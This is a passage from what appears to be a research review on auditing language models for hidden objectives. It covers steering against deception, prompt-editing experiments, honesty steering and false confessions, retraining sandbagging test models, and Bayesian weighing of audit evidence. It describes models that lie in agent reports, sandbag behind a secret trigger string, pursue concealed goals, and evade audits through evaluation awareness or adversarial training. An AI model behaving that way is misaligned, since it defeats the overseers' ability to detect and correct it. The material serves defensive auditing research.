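| Range of six random directions | | 47.4–55.1 | 44.7–59.9 | 40.2–63.8 |

The direction from instructed deception lowers the rate steadily and by much more than any random direction. The direction from spontaneous deception reduces deception at low strength but increases it at high strength, so an auditor who tried only one strength could reach either conclusion. In the same experiments, the instructed direction at strength 1.5 cut outright fabrication from 6.2% to 3.7%, but a random direction cut it further, to 3.1%. Six random directions are also a small set for comparison, since a seventh would score lower than all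 six about one time in seven by chance.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) applies these controls to agents that file false reports. The researchers chose a steering strength on one set of episodes and tested it on 110 new ones. The rate of lies was 45% under steering towards honesty, compared with 67% under steering in a random direction. Thirty reports that were lies under random steering were not lies under honesty steering, while 11 changed the other way. Honesty steering also damaged some reports. 80% stayed intact, compared with 96% under random steering, and at higher strengths the reports broke down. When the researchers let the agents continue whole episodes under steering, the benefit did not carry over.

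Steering with the directions that best detected these lies did not reduce them. An auditor who steers with the best probe's direction and sees no change might wrongly conclude that nothing in the activations controls the lying.

### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

An NLA lets an auditor write an intervention in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in a small experiment. The user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, includes a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but when the line is included it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

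The researchers ran the NLA on the token that closes the line of code, where the descriptions said that even numbers were rewarded. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and converted both versions back into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction for steering:

h′ = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

Here α is the size of the change relative to the original activation. The researchers averaged the direction over five descriptions, added it at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times.

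The model then followed the user's request and gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number, so the edit had not simply broken the model. The edited description changed only what the model seemed to believe about the reward. It contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the choice followed from the apparent belief.

In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet that would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse and steered the model with the difference. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely. The steering also worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were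 odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The reward experiment is good evidence that the NLA's description captured something the model was using. However, the random vector used as a control probably doesn't represent anything in particular, so a stricter control would be an edit of similar size to an unrelated part of the description. The behaviour is also fragile, since changing the size of the reward changes how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. Because the reward was written in the prompt, the experiment does not show that the same edit would work on an objective learned in training.

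### Editing prompts with CHIVE

When an auditor suspects that something in the prompt is responsible, it is simpler to edit the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE. It looks for unexpected behaviour that nobody planted, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots, and works in four steps:

1. The model under investigation answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
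2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Some of the edits test rival explanations.
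4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard those with low ratings.

Fixing the question early is important because the agent then can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script had a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers got the range wrong. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The wrong range apparently came from the input names rather than the arithmetic in the code.

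An investigation like this costs about $2 and needs only black-box access. It shows what in the prompt triggers a behaviour, but not what the model learned in training. To establish a shared objective, an auditor would still need something like the news-article test of the chocolate model.

### Three tools that did not help

CHIVE produces thousands of edits with known results, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. A language model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. In some runs it could also use one of these tools up to five times. It could not run the edit or steer the model, because that would have revealed the answer.

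The table shows the AUROC of these predictions on 1,294 edits for Gemma.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. The result was the same for a second, smaller model, and allowing more tool calls made no difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, without success.

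The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the connection for three. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing, which lowered its accuracy on edits that mattered from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on edits that didn't from 74% to 81%.

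Sometimes a description misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect, although it had got this right without the NLA.

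Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to the investigations of Claude Opus 4.6. They described four of the puzzling behaviours to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Asked about the replies in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty translated training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The people writing the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, an auditor should probably ask a language model for hypotheses before training an expensive NLA.

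### Why planted objectives give better results

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted objectives, including the chocolate model's. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active when the model starts its answer but doesn't appear in the prompt. Similarly, the concept of reward models stands out in the chocolate model's activations when it is writing a recipe.

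In the CHIVE cases, the cause is in the prompt, so an auditor would expect to find both "max" and the wrong range in Gemma's activations. The auditor needs to know how the two are connected, which the tools rarely show.

An objective that arose in ordinary training would fall between these cases. It would be in the weights, not the prompt, so it might stand out as a planted one does. But it would probably leave a fainter trace, as other planted behaviours did when researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. So although CHIVE suggests that an auditor should test a causal explanation from one of these tools before accepting it, it does not show that the tools would miss a natural hidden objective.

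### Two results for honesty steering

Auditors can also use steering to question a model. They add a direction associated with honesty and ask the model about its objectives, hoping it will disclose what it was trained to hide. Two studies of this method got very different results.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigator agent various tools for auditing 56 test models with hidden behaviours. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This fell to 22.3% when it could also see how the model would write each answer under honesty steering, in which a direction made from pairs of honest and dishonest responses was added at every token. Steering with a direction made from openings that invite a confession worked better, beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

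Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, then tried their own honesty direction on some of the same models. With steering, the agent's success rate rose from 42–44% to 83–91%.

Herbster and colleagues used only the models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, which are the easiest to audit, so the comparison overstates the difference between the two methods. The original honesty tool scored 35% to 39% on those models, so it did less harm there than overall. But the new method did more than twice as well on the same models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference.

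The new direction came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and then either admitted it or evaded the question. Herbster and colleagues also steered only at tokens that looked dishonest. They measured how far each activation lay along the honesty direction, a number ρ, and left the token alone if ρ was above a threshold m. Otherwise one of their two methods moved it to a fixed target s:

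h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, if ρ < m

The other method reflects the activation across the threshold, so the most dishonest-looking tokens move the furthest. For example, with a threshold of 2, a full reflection would move a token from −1 to 5.

Both methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Moving tokens to a fixed target lowered it from 82.2 to 65.8, because many ordinary tokens also fell below the threshold. Reflection lowered it only to 78.9.

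### How steering can create a false confession

All of the scenarios used to make the new direction involved something to confess, so the direction may represent admitting a fault at least as much as telling the truth. Either would lead a model with a hidden objective to the same answer, but steering an ordinary model towards admission could make it invent an objective that it doesn't have. Even without steering, the original Llama 3.3 70B, on which both studies built their test models, falsely claimed a hidden objective when Cooney and colleagues asked it.

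The gains on AuditBench cannot show how often this happens, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. The agent also submits ten guesses and needs only one to be right, so a few false confessions would have little effect on its score. Suppose, for illustration, that steering gets a confession from 85% of models with a hidden objective and from 60% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.4, and a confession would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 14%.

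As with prefilling, an auditor can check for this by steering the original model in the same direction and at the same strength. The auditor looks for a confession that recurs only in the suspect model. Such a confession is even better evidence if it predicts behaviour the auditor hasn't seen yet.

Even a true confession may concern something harmless. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the direction for concealing harmless instructions with the direction for concealing harmful ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.80 in one model, against about 0.03 for random directions, and 0.97 in another, almost as high as two estimates of the same direction would give. A model keeping a company's instructions confidential may therefore look much the same internally as one hiding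 a plan for sabotage, and steering against concealment would affect both.

### Retraining a model that may be underperforming

Further training is the most drastic intervention. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game between two teams. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers.

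One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a secret string. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges that involved tools.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, edit prompts and use probes. They classified only Oak correctly, flagged all three benign models, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Prompt edits caused much of the trouble. The auditors tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model. But benign models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model they used for comparison was a poor control.

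The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score on the rest of the test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one benign model. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, where training on one solution would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. They wrongly lowered their suspicion of Oak, so they finished with two of five correct.

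Benign models also improved after retraining. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted model on a set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves. A jump after retraining is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging unless the auditor knows how much a benign model would gain on the same test. With so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a false-alarm rate.

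After the game, they tried adding random noise to the weights, which might disrupt sandbagging more than real ability. The best score across the noise levels averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model sandbagged, and 1.04 times on tasks where it didn't. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to show an improvement even when there is no effect, so the small gain on tasks without sandbagging is not surprising.

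Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to decide whether it was holding back. Retraining is less useful for a hidden objective like the chocolate model's, which doesn't show up as a low score on a test with correct answers. A developer could train the model to stop adding chocolate to recipes and leave the objective intact. Real sandbaggers might also be harder to retrain than these models, which the researchers built to follow a simple rule.

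### Training a model to report on itself

An auditor could instead train the model to be more forthcoming and then ask about its objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gives a false answer to a factual question and then admits it when asked. In the rest, it gives a true answer and confirms it. None of the conversations mention hidden objectives.

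The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it not to reveal the goal. Afterwards, they asked whether it had one. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of positive results that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

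The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98, with a false-alarm rate of 0% to 1% on tasks without a secret goal. It revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use made no difference on three of the four tasks.

Variations of the training help explain why it works. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers already written for it, it no longer revealed any details of its goals. On questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to admit what it believed to be false mostly worked, but training it to admit what was actually false mostly failed. This suggests that the model learns to report its own beliefs, not just to say "no" more often.

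The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. Confessing meant breaking an instruction, so weaker obedience could explain part of the effect, though Li and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause.

A likelihood ratio of around 100 would be excellent in an audit, but these goals were written in the model's instructions. The trained model could even report goals from transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced, although less accurately, and the cover stories then worked better. In both cases, the model could read the goal as text. An objective learned in training may not be written anywhere the model can read, and the model may not be able to describe it.

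Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model can learn to report accurately on itself without any special access to its own workings. An auditor who uses self-report training on a suspect model should give the same training to the version from before the suspicious training stage, and count only the confessions that the earlier version doesn't make.

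## How partly independent lines of evidence add up

Suppose an audit has produced one finding of each of the five kinds, all pointing to a hidden objective, and the auditor has estimated a likelihood ratio for each. Multiplying the five ratios together would usually overstate the evidence, because several of the findings may have the same cause.

### Adding one finding at a time

Let H stand for "the model has a hidden objective", and let E₁ and E₂ be two findings. If H is true, the probability of both findings is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

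P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The same equation holds if H is false. Dividing the version for a true H by the version for a false H gives the likelihood ratio (LR) for the two findings together. Repeating this step for each further finding gives the general rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ given E₁) × LR(E₃ given E₁ and E₂) × …

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the model has a hidden objective, before and after the audit. LR(E₂ given E₁) is how often models with a hidden objective show the second finding, divided by how often models without one do, counting only models that have already shown the first.

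An auditor can multiply the simple ratios only if the findings are conditionally independent. This means that, both among models with a hidden objective and among models without one, those that show one finding are no more likely than the rest to show another.

Suppose a probe and a feature method each flag 80% of models with a hidden objective and 20% of models without one. Each positive then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two conditionally independent positives would have a combined ratio of 16. But if both methods respond to nearly the same direction in the activations, the feature method might flag 90% of the probe-flagged models that have an objective and 70% of those that don't. The second positive would then have a ratio of only 90/70, or about 1.3, and the combined ratio would be about 5.

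The next table applies the rule to a full audit of a model like the chocolate model, again with invented numbers.

| Finding | Ratio by itself | Ratio given the findings above it | Reason for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd behaviours in varied scenarios | 5 | 5 | |
| Training documents about reward models | 10 | 6 | The behaviours told the auditor what to search for |
| A probe flags the model's denial as a lie | 4 | 1.5 | Having read the documents may affect the probe's score |
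| Features related to reward models are active | 3 | 1.2 | The features and the probe read similar directions |
| Removing those features stops the behaviours | 8 | 6 | The auditor chose what to remove from the features |
| All five together | 4,800 | 324 | |

If the auditor starts with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, the simple ratios raise it to about 98%. Allowing for overlap lowers this to about 77%, which makes the chance that there is no hidden objective more than ten times as high. The order in which the auditor considers the findings changes the individual ratios but not their product. If the auditor had looked at the features first, the features would have had their full ratio of 3, and the other findings would have added less.

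To measure the ratios in the third column, researchers would have to run all five kinds of test on the same large set of models, some with hidden objectives and some without. Until someone does, auditors have to estimate the ratios. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how engineers should argue that a system is safe, recommends weighing evidence by similar measures, but usually in rough terms such as low, medium and high. Even rough estimates can expose worthless evidence, such as many passed random tests when nobody knows whether the procedure that marks them can recognise a failure. Clean Petri transcripts would be worthless for the same reason if nobody had checked the judge model.

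The rule also combines all possible hidden objectives into a single hypothesis. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that infers the reward a model seems to be optimizing and how uncertain that inference is, then reduces the uncertainty in steps. The method could show an auditor that several objectives still fit the evidence.

### Two limits

Suppose that when a model has no hidden objective, there is a probability c that some shared error turns every test positive. The probability of all positives is then at least c without an objective, and it can't be more than 1 with one. Therefore

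likelihood ratio of all positives ≤ 1/c

If c is 2%, the ratio is at most 50. A 1% prior then gives odds of at most 50 to 99, a probability just under 34%. The ratio of 324 in the table is possible only if c is about 0.3% or less.

A similar limit applies to a clean audit. Suppose that when a model has a hidden objective, there is a probability m that concealment defeats every test. The probability of a clean audit is then at least m with an objective and at most 1 without one:

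likelihood ratio of a clean audit ≥ m

A clean audit can therefore divide the odds of a hidden objective by at most 1/m. With a 10% prior, the probability can fall no lower than about 2.2% if m is 20%, or about 5.3% if m is 50%.

Adding tests doesn't change either limit if the same failure affects the new tests too. It also takes many models to show that c is small. An auditor would have to run the full set of tests on about 150 ordinary models, and find none that tests positive on all of them, to be 95% confident that c is below 2%.

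### When agreement is too good

More agreement can even weaken the evidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, use the example of a police line-up. They assume, based on earlier experiments, that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. They also allow for a small chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

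If this happens in 1% of line-ups, and guilt and innocence start equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even at a rate of one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Witnesses in a fair line-up often fail to recognise a guilty suspect, so a long run without dissent suggests that something has gone wrong. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges had unanimously condemned to death.

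Auditing tests also often miss hidden objectives. The table below uses an assumed hit rate of 40% and false-alarm rate of 2% for each test, similar to the better lie probes. It compares fully independent tests with tests that have a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes them all come out positive, whether or not there is a hidden objective.

| Number of tests, all positive | Joint ratio if independent | Joint ratio with the shared fault |
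|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 400 | 16 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 7 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 2 |

Five independent tests like these would all catch a real objective only about 1% of the time, so a shared fault explains five positives about as well as a real objective does. The auditor can check for a shared fault by running the same tests for an objective that the model almost certainly lacks. If those also come out positive, the tests probably share a fault.

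### What the tests have in common

The five kinds of evidence use different materials and methods, but this does not make them conditionally independent. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent.

| Shared cause | Tests it can affect together | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
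|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis guides every search | All five kinds | Give auditors a false hypothesis and count the tests that seem to confirm it | Use separate auditors who don't see each other's findings |
| Probes and features read the same direction | Probes, features, and steering based on either | Compare the directions, and check whether both methods make mistakes on the same models | Remove the probe's direction before looking for features |
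| Common training data | Data searches, model comparisons, probes, SAEs and NLAs | Run the tests on a model that has read the documents but does not act on them | Train the tools on general text, and add tests of behaviour |
| Evaluation awareness | All tests of behaviour | Make the tests more and less realistic and compare the results | Use real tasks, and add evidence from the training data |
| Adversarial training | Direct questions, prefilling and possibly probes | Audit a test model before and after this training, and count the methods that stop working together | Use methods that the training did not target |

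A guiding hypothesis may be the easiest of these to overlook. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues evaluated the output of their tools in two ways. They asked one language model to guess the hidden behaviour from the output alone. They told another model what the behaviour was and asked whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. They point out that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. The second method is therefore good for comparing tools, but an auditor with a wrong hypothesis will also find it easy to see support for that hypothesis. Researchers could measure this by giving the second model a false description and counting how many pieces of output it still rates as strong evidence.

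A probe and a feature method can both be useful even when their evidence overlaps. After a positive probe result, finding a feature related to reward models may hardly change the odds that a hidden objective exists, but it suggests what the objective might be, which the probe does not. Li and colleagues describe their self-report training as stackable with other auditing techniques, meaning that an auditor can use them together. This does not show that its errors are independent of theirs.

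Shared training data can set a surprisingly low limit on the joint ratio of several tests. Suppose 5% of models without a hidden objective were trained on documents about reward-model biases, and that these documents are enough to make the data search, the probe and the feature method all give positive results. Then c is at least 5% for those three tests, and their joint ratio can't exceed 20. Adding behavioural tests and interventions can raise the ratio above 20, because a model that never acts on the documents has no odd behaviour to find or remove.

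Evaluation awareness and adversarial training mainly raise m, the chance that every test misses. For example, the adversarial training in the replication of the chocolate model would have made almost any number of direct questions fail, but not an audit that also counted odd behaviours.

### The argument over varied evidence

In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, quotes earlier philosophers who considered it "undeniable" and a "truism". The usual argument is that each repetition of a test adds less evidence, because the result becomes easier to predict, whether or not the hypothesis is true, while a different test still has a good chance of revealing a mistake.

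Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this can fail. In their model, an instrument has a probability r of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it ignores the truth and gives a positive result at random, with probability a. They compare two positives from the same instrument with one positive from each of two independent instruments. In the simplest case, where a reliable instrument detects the hypothesis itself, the likelihood ratios are

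one instrument: [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]

two instruments: [r + (1 − r)a]² / [(1 − r)a]²

If r and a are both 0.2, the ratio is 7.25 for two positives from one instrument and about 5.1 for one positive from each of two instruments. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the second positive is a good sign that the instrument works, which makes the first more believable. Two instruments give a higher ratio only when 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is above zero, which requires the instruments to be fairly trustworthy or prone to false positives.

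Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable instruments are more often biased than random. If a broken instrument always gives the same answer, repeating the test adds no evidence. With the same values of r and a, two positives from one instrument then have a ratio of only 2.25, while two positives from independent instruments still have a ratio of about 5.1. Most auditing tools are closer to this biased instrument than to a random one. A probe gives the same score every time it reads the same activation, and a judge model that is too quick to flag one transcript will probably be too quick to flag the next.

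Claveau also found that a small increase in independence could sometimes weaken the evidence, even in this model. Landes replied that the measure of partial independence behind this result sometimes produces negative probabilities. With a simpler measure, more independence always strengthens the evidence in Claveau's model, although Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples still stand.

Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, made both kinds of instrument more realistic. Their reliable instruments make occasional random errors, and their biased ones tend to give a positive result but don't always. The thesis still fails, but in fewer cases. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* explains that the outcome depends on which kind of instrument has the higher likelihood ratio. Repeating the same test is better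 only if a positive from a biased instrument is stronger evidence than one from a reliable instrument, which should be rare when the bias is severe.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives a counterexample that is more troubling for auditors. It distinguishes varying the sources of evidence from varying which consequences of the hypothesis those sources check. In its model, two fully independent sources always support the hypothesis more strongly than one shared source. But checking a second consequence with the same source can make the hypothesis less likely, even when the result is positive. In one example, the first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, and a positive result for a different consequence then lowers it to 67%. Each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so positive results for both make it more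 likely that the source is biased towards positives. The probability of such a bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first result and to 67% after the second.

If one judge model reads both the recipes and the training data and finds a rare sign of a hidden objective in each, both findings depend on the same judge, even though they come from different sources. Using a different judge for the data would help more than having the same one look for further signs.

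Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with many exceptions. For small increases in the variety of consequences, it is wrong in more than a quarter of the combinations of values they examined. Some of these combinations may hardly ever occur, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often the thesis fails in practice. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, considered people who can give only a range for each probability, as most auditors would have to. They found that more varied evidence can fail to confirm the hypothesis more strongly or to reduce uncertainty.

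It is also unclear how to measure variety. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) argues that two accounts of variety based on probability do not track a meaningful property of the evidence. An auditor could increase the number of kinds of evidence just by counting prefilling and direct questions separately. The odds rule avoids this problem, because the joint ratio is the same however the auditor divides up the findings.

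The debate also bears on how researchers test auditing methods. In *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, Casini and Landes (2022) conclude that agreement between several highly simplified models can support a claim about the real world, but that repeating the same model sometimes confirms more when the models' assumptions are not independent. If an auditing method works on test models built in seven different ways, its success probably doesn't depend on one training method. But the researchers planted the behaviour in all seven cases, so the agreement can't show that the method would work on an objective that arose by itself.

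### When findings conflict

So far the findings have all agreed, which may be unusual in a real audit. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* defines a robust hypothesis as one supported by several techniques with independent background assumptions, but techniques often disagree. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases because different kinds of evidence can't be combined coherently. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) responds that robustness can still be a useful aim in clinical research when results conflict.

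The objection is partly right, because nobody can directly compare a probe score with a suspicious document. Likelihood ratios put both on the same scale, but the comparison is only as good as the auditor's estimates of those ratios. Suppose that in the five-part audit above, the probe and the features had both been negative, with ratios of 0.6 and 0.8 given the earlier findings. If the other ratios stayed the same, the joint ratio would be about 86, and the final probability would be about 47% instead of 77%.

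Counting three positives against two negatives would treat all five findings as equally strong. Here the negatives are weaker evidence because the tests that produced them often miss hidden objectives. A negative from a test that rarely misses could outweigh several positives. Extra evidence can do harm if it is weighted wrongly, as when Gemini became much worse at predicting the effects of prompt edits after it received NLA descriptions.

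The way the lines of evidence disagree may also favour one explanation over another. The table shows roughly what an auditor might expect under each of four explanations.

| Explanation | Odd behaviours in tests | New behaviours in situations that training did not cover | Features related to reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared hidden objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate habits | Yes | No | Probably not |
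| Knowledge of the documents, with no tendency to act on them | No | No | Possibly |
| A shared hidden objective in a model that recognises the tests | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |

The last two rows look similar, so more tests of the same kind would not help much in telling them apart, but more realistic tests might.

But an auditor can't use concealment to dismiss every negative result. If a positive result is more likely with a hidden objective than without one, a negative result must be less likely with one, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each case. An auditor who treats odd behaviour as evidence of a hidden objective must therefore treat its absence as at least slight evidence against one. The possibility of concealment can bring the likelihood ratio for a negative result close to 1, but not above it.

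## The order of steps in an audit

The order in which an auditor looks for evidence affects what they find, because a search of the training data needs search terms and a probe needs labels, and both usually come from an earlier step. Once the auditor has the findings, their joint likelihood ratio is the same in whatever order the auditor weighs them.

No study has compared full orderings of the five kinds of evidence. The order below is inferred from results on the separate methods, and a different order may suit some models better.

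| Step | What it hands to the next steps | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question, the access and the comparison models | A claim to test and models to compare | |
| 2. Record hypotheses and stopping rules | A dated log and a budget | |
| 3. Search behaviour broadly | Odd behaviours, with their rates in each model | To step 1 if the comparison models show them too |
| 4. Form rival explanations | Predictions that differ between the explanations | To step 3 if they all predict the same thing |
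| 5. Search the training data | Possible causes, and behaviours to look for | To step 3 if the data suggest untested behaviours |
| 6. Read features | Concepts that are active during the behaviours | To step 4 if they suggest a new explanation |
| 7. Build probes, once labels exist | A detector for searching many transcripts | To step 5 or 6 if the probe tracks only the topic |
| 8. Intervene | Evidence about what causes the behaviours | To step 4 if the suspected cause makes no difference |
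| 9. Test predictions on fresh cases | A result to report | To step 4 if the predictions fail |

The chocolate model can serve as an example for each step. Results marked as illustrative are invented.

### Before the first test

The auditor first decides whether to test for odd behaviour, a shared objective or concealment, because each requires different comparisons. For example, the auditor can usefully compare the chocolate model with the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and, if the developer has kept it, with the version that had been trained on the documents about the Oxford study but not yet trained to act on them.

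The next step is to write down the plan, because an audit involves many small choices that can change the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

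Vaccaro recommends recording the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the treatment of refusals and the rule for interpreting the result before collecting any data. If a language model will score the answers, its version and instructions should be recorded too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar precaution with the model that graded their agents' audit reports. They adjusted its instructions until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, then froze the instructions and graded all the runs.

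Nobody can plan a whole audit in advance, because much of the work is following leads. Vaccaro's solution is to separate exploratory work, which produces hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them, and to disclose any pilot tests. In the order above, steps 3 to 8 are mostly exploratory and step 9 is confirmatory.

A dated log helps keep the two apart. The investigator agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench keeps a log of its observations and a list of candidate behaviours. A human auditor could do the same and also note what would count against each candidate. For the chocolate model, an entry might read, "The model promotes sweet foods. It would count against this if the model added chocolate to soup but never honey."

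### When to stop

A standard significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing unusual is going on. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who checks the p-value after every trial and never has to stop is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

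They recommend a running score called an e-process, which allows an auditor to stop at any time. Their method looks for kinds of input on which a system's accuracy falls below some threshold, but auditors can adapt the simplest version to a suspicious behaviour. The score E starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by

probability of the result at the suspected rate / probability of the result at the ordinary rate

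The auditor stops and reports a finding once E reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The chance that E ever gets that high for an ordinary model is at most α.

Suppose ordinary models add chocolate to at most 5% of savoury recipes, and the auditor suspects a rate of 20%. The score E starts at 1. Each recipe with chocolate multiplies E by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each recipe without it multiplies E by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the auditor waits until E reaches 20. Three recipes with chocolate and six without bring E to about 23, so the auditor could stop after nine recipes.

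The auditor may choose each recipe based on earlier results, but 5% must then be an upper limit for every kind of recipe they might choose. Mole, a Mexican sauce, often contains chocolate, so an auditor who began choosing more Mexican recipes could get a false alarm from an ordinary model. Tracking several behaviours also requires a stricter rule. With ten behaviours, the auditor can average the ten scores and stop when the average reaches 20, so a single behaviour could need a score as high as 200.

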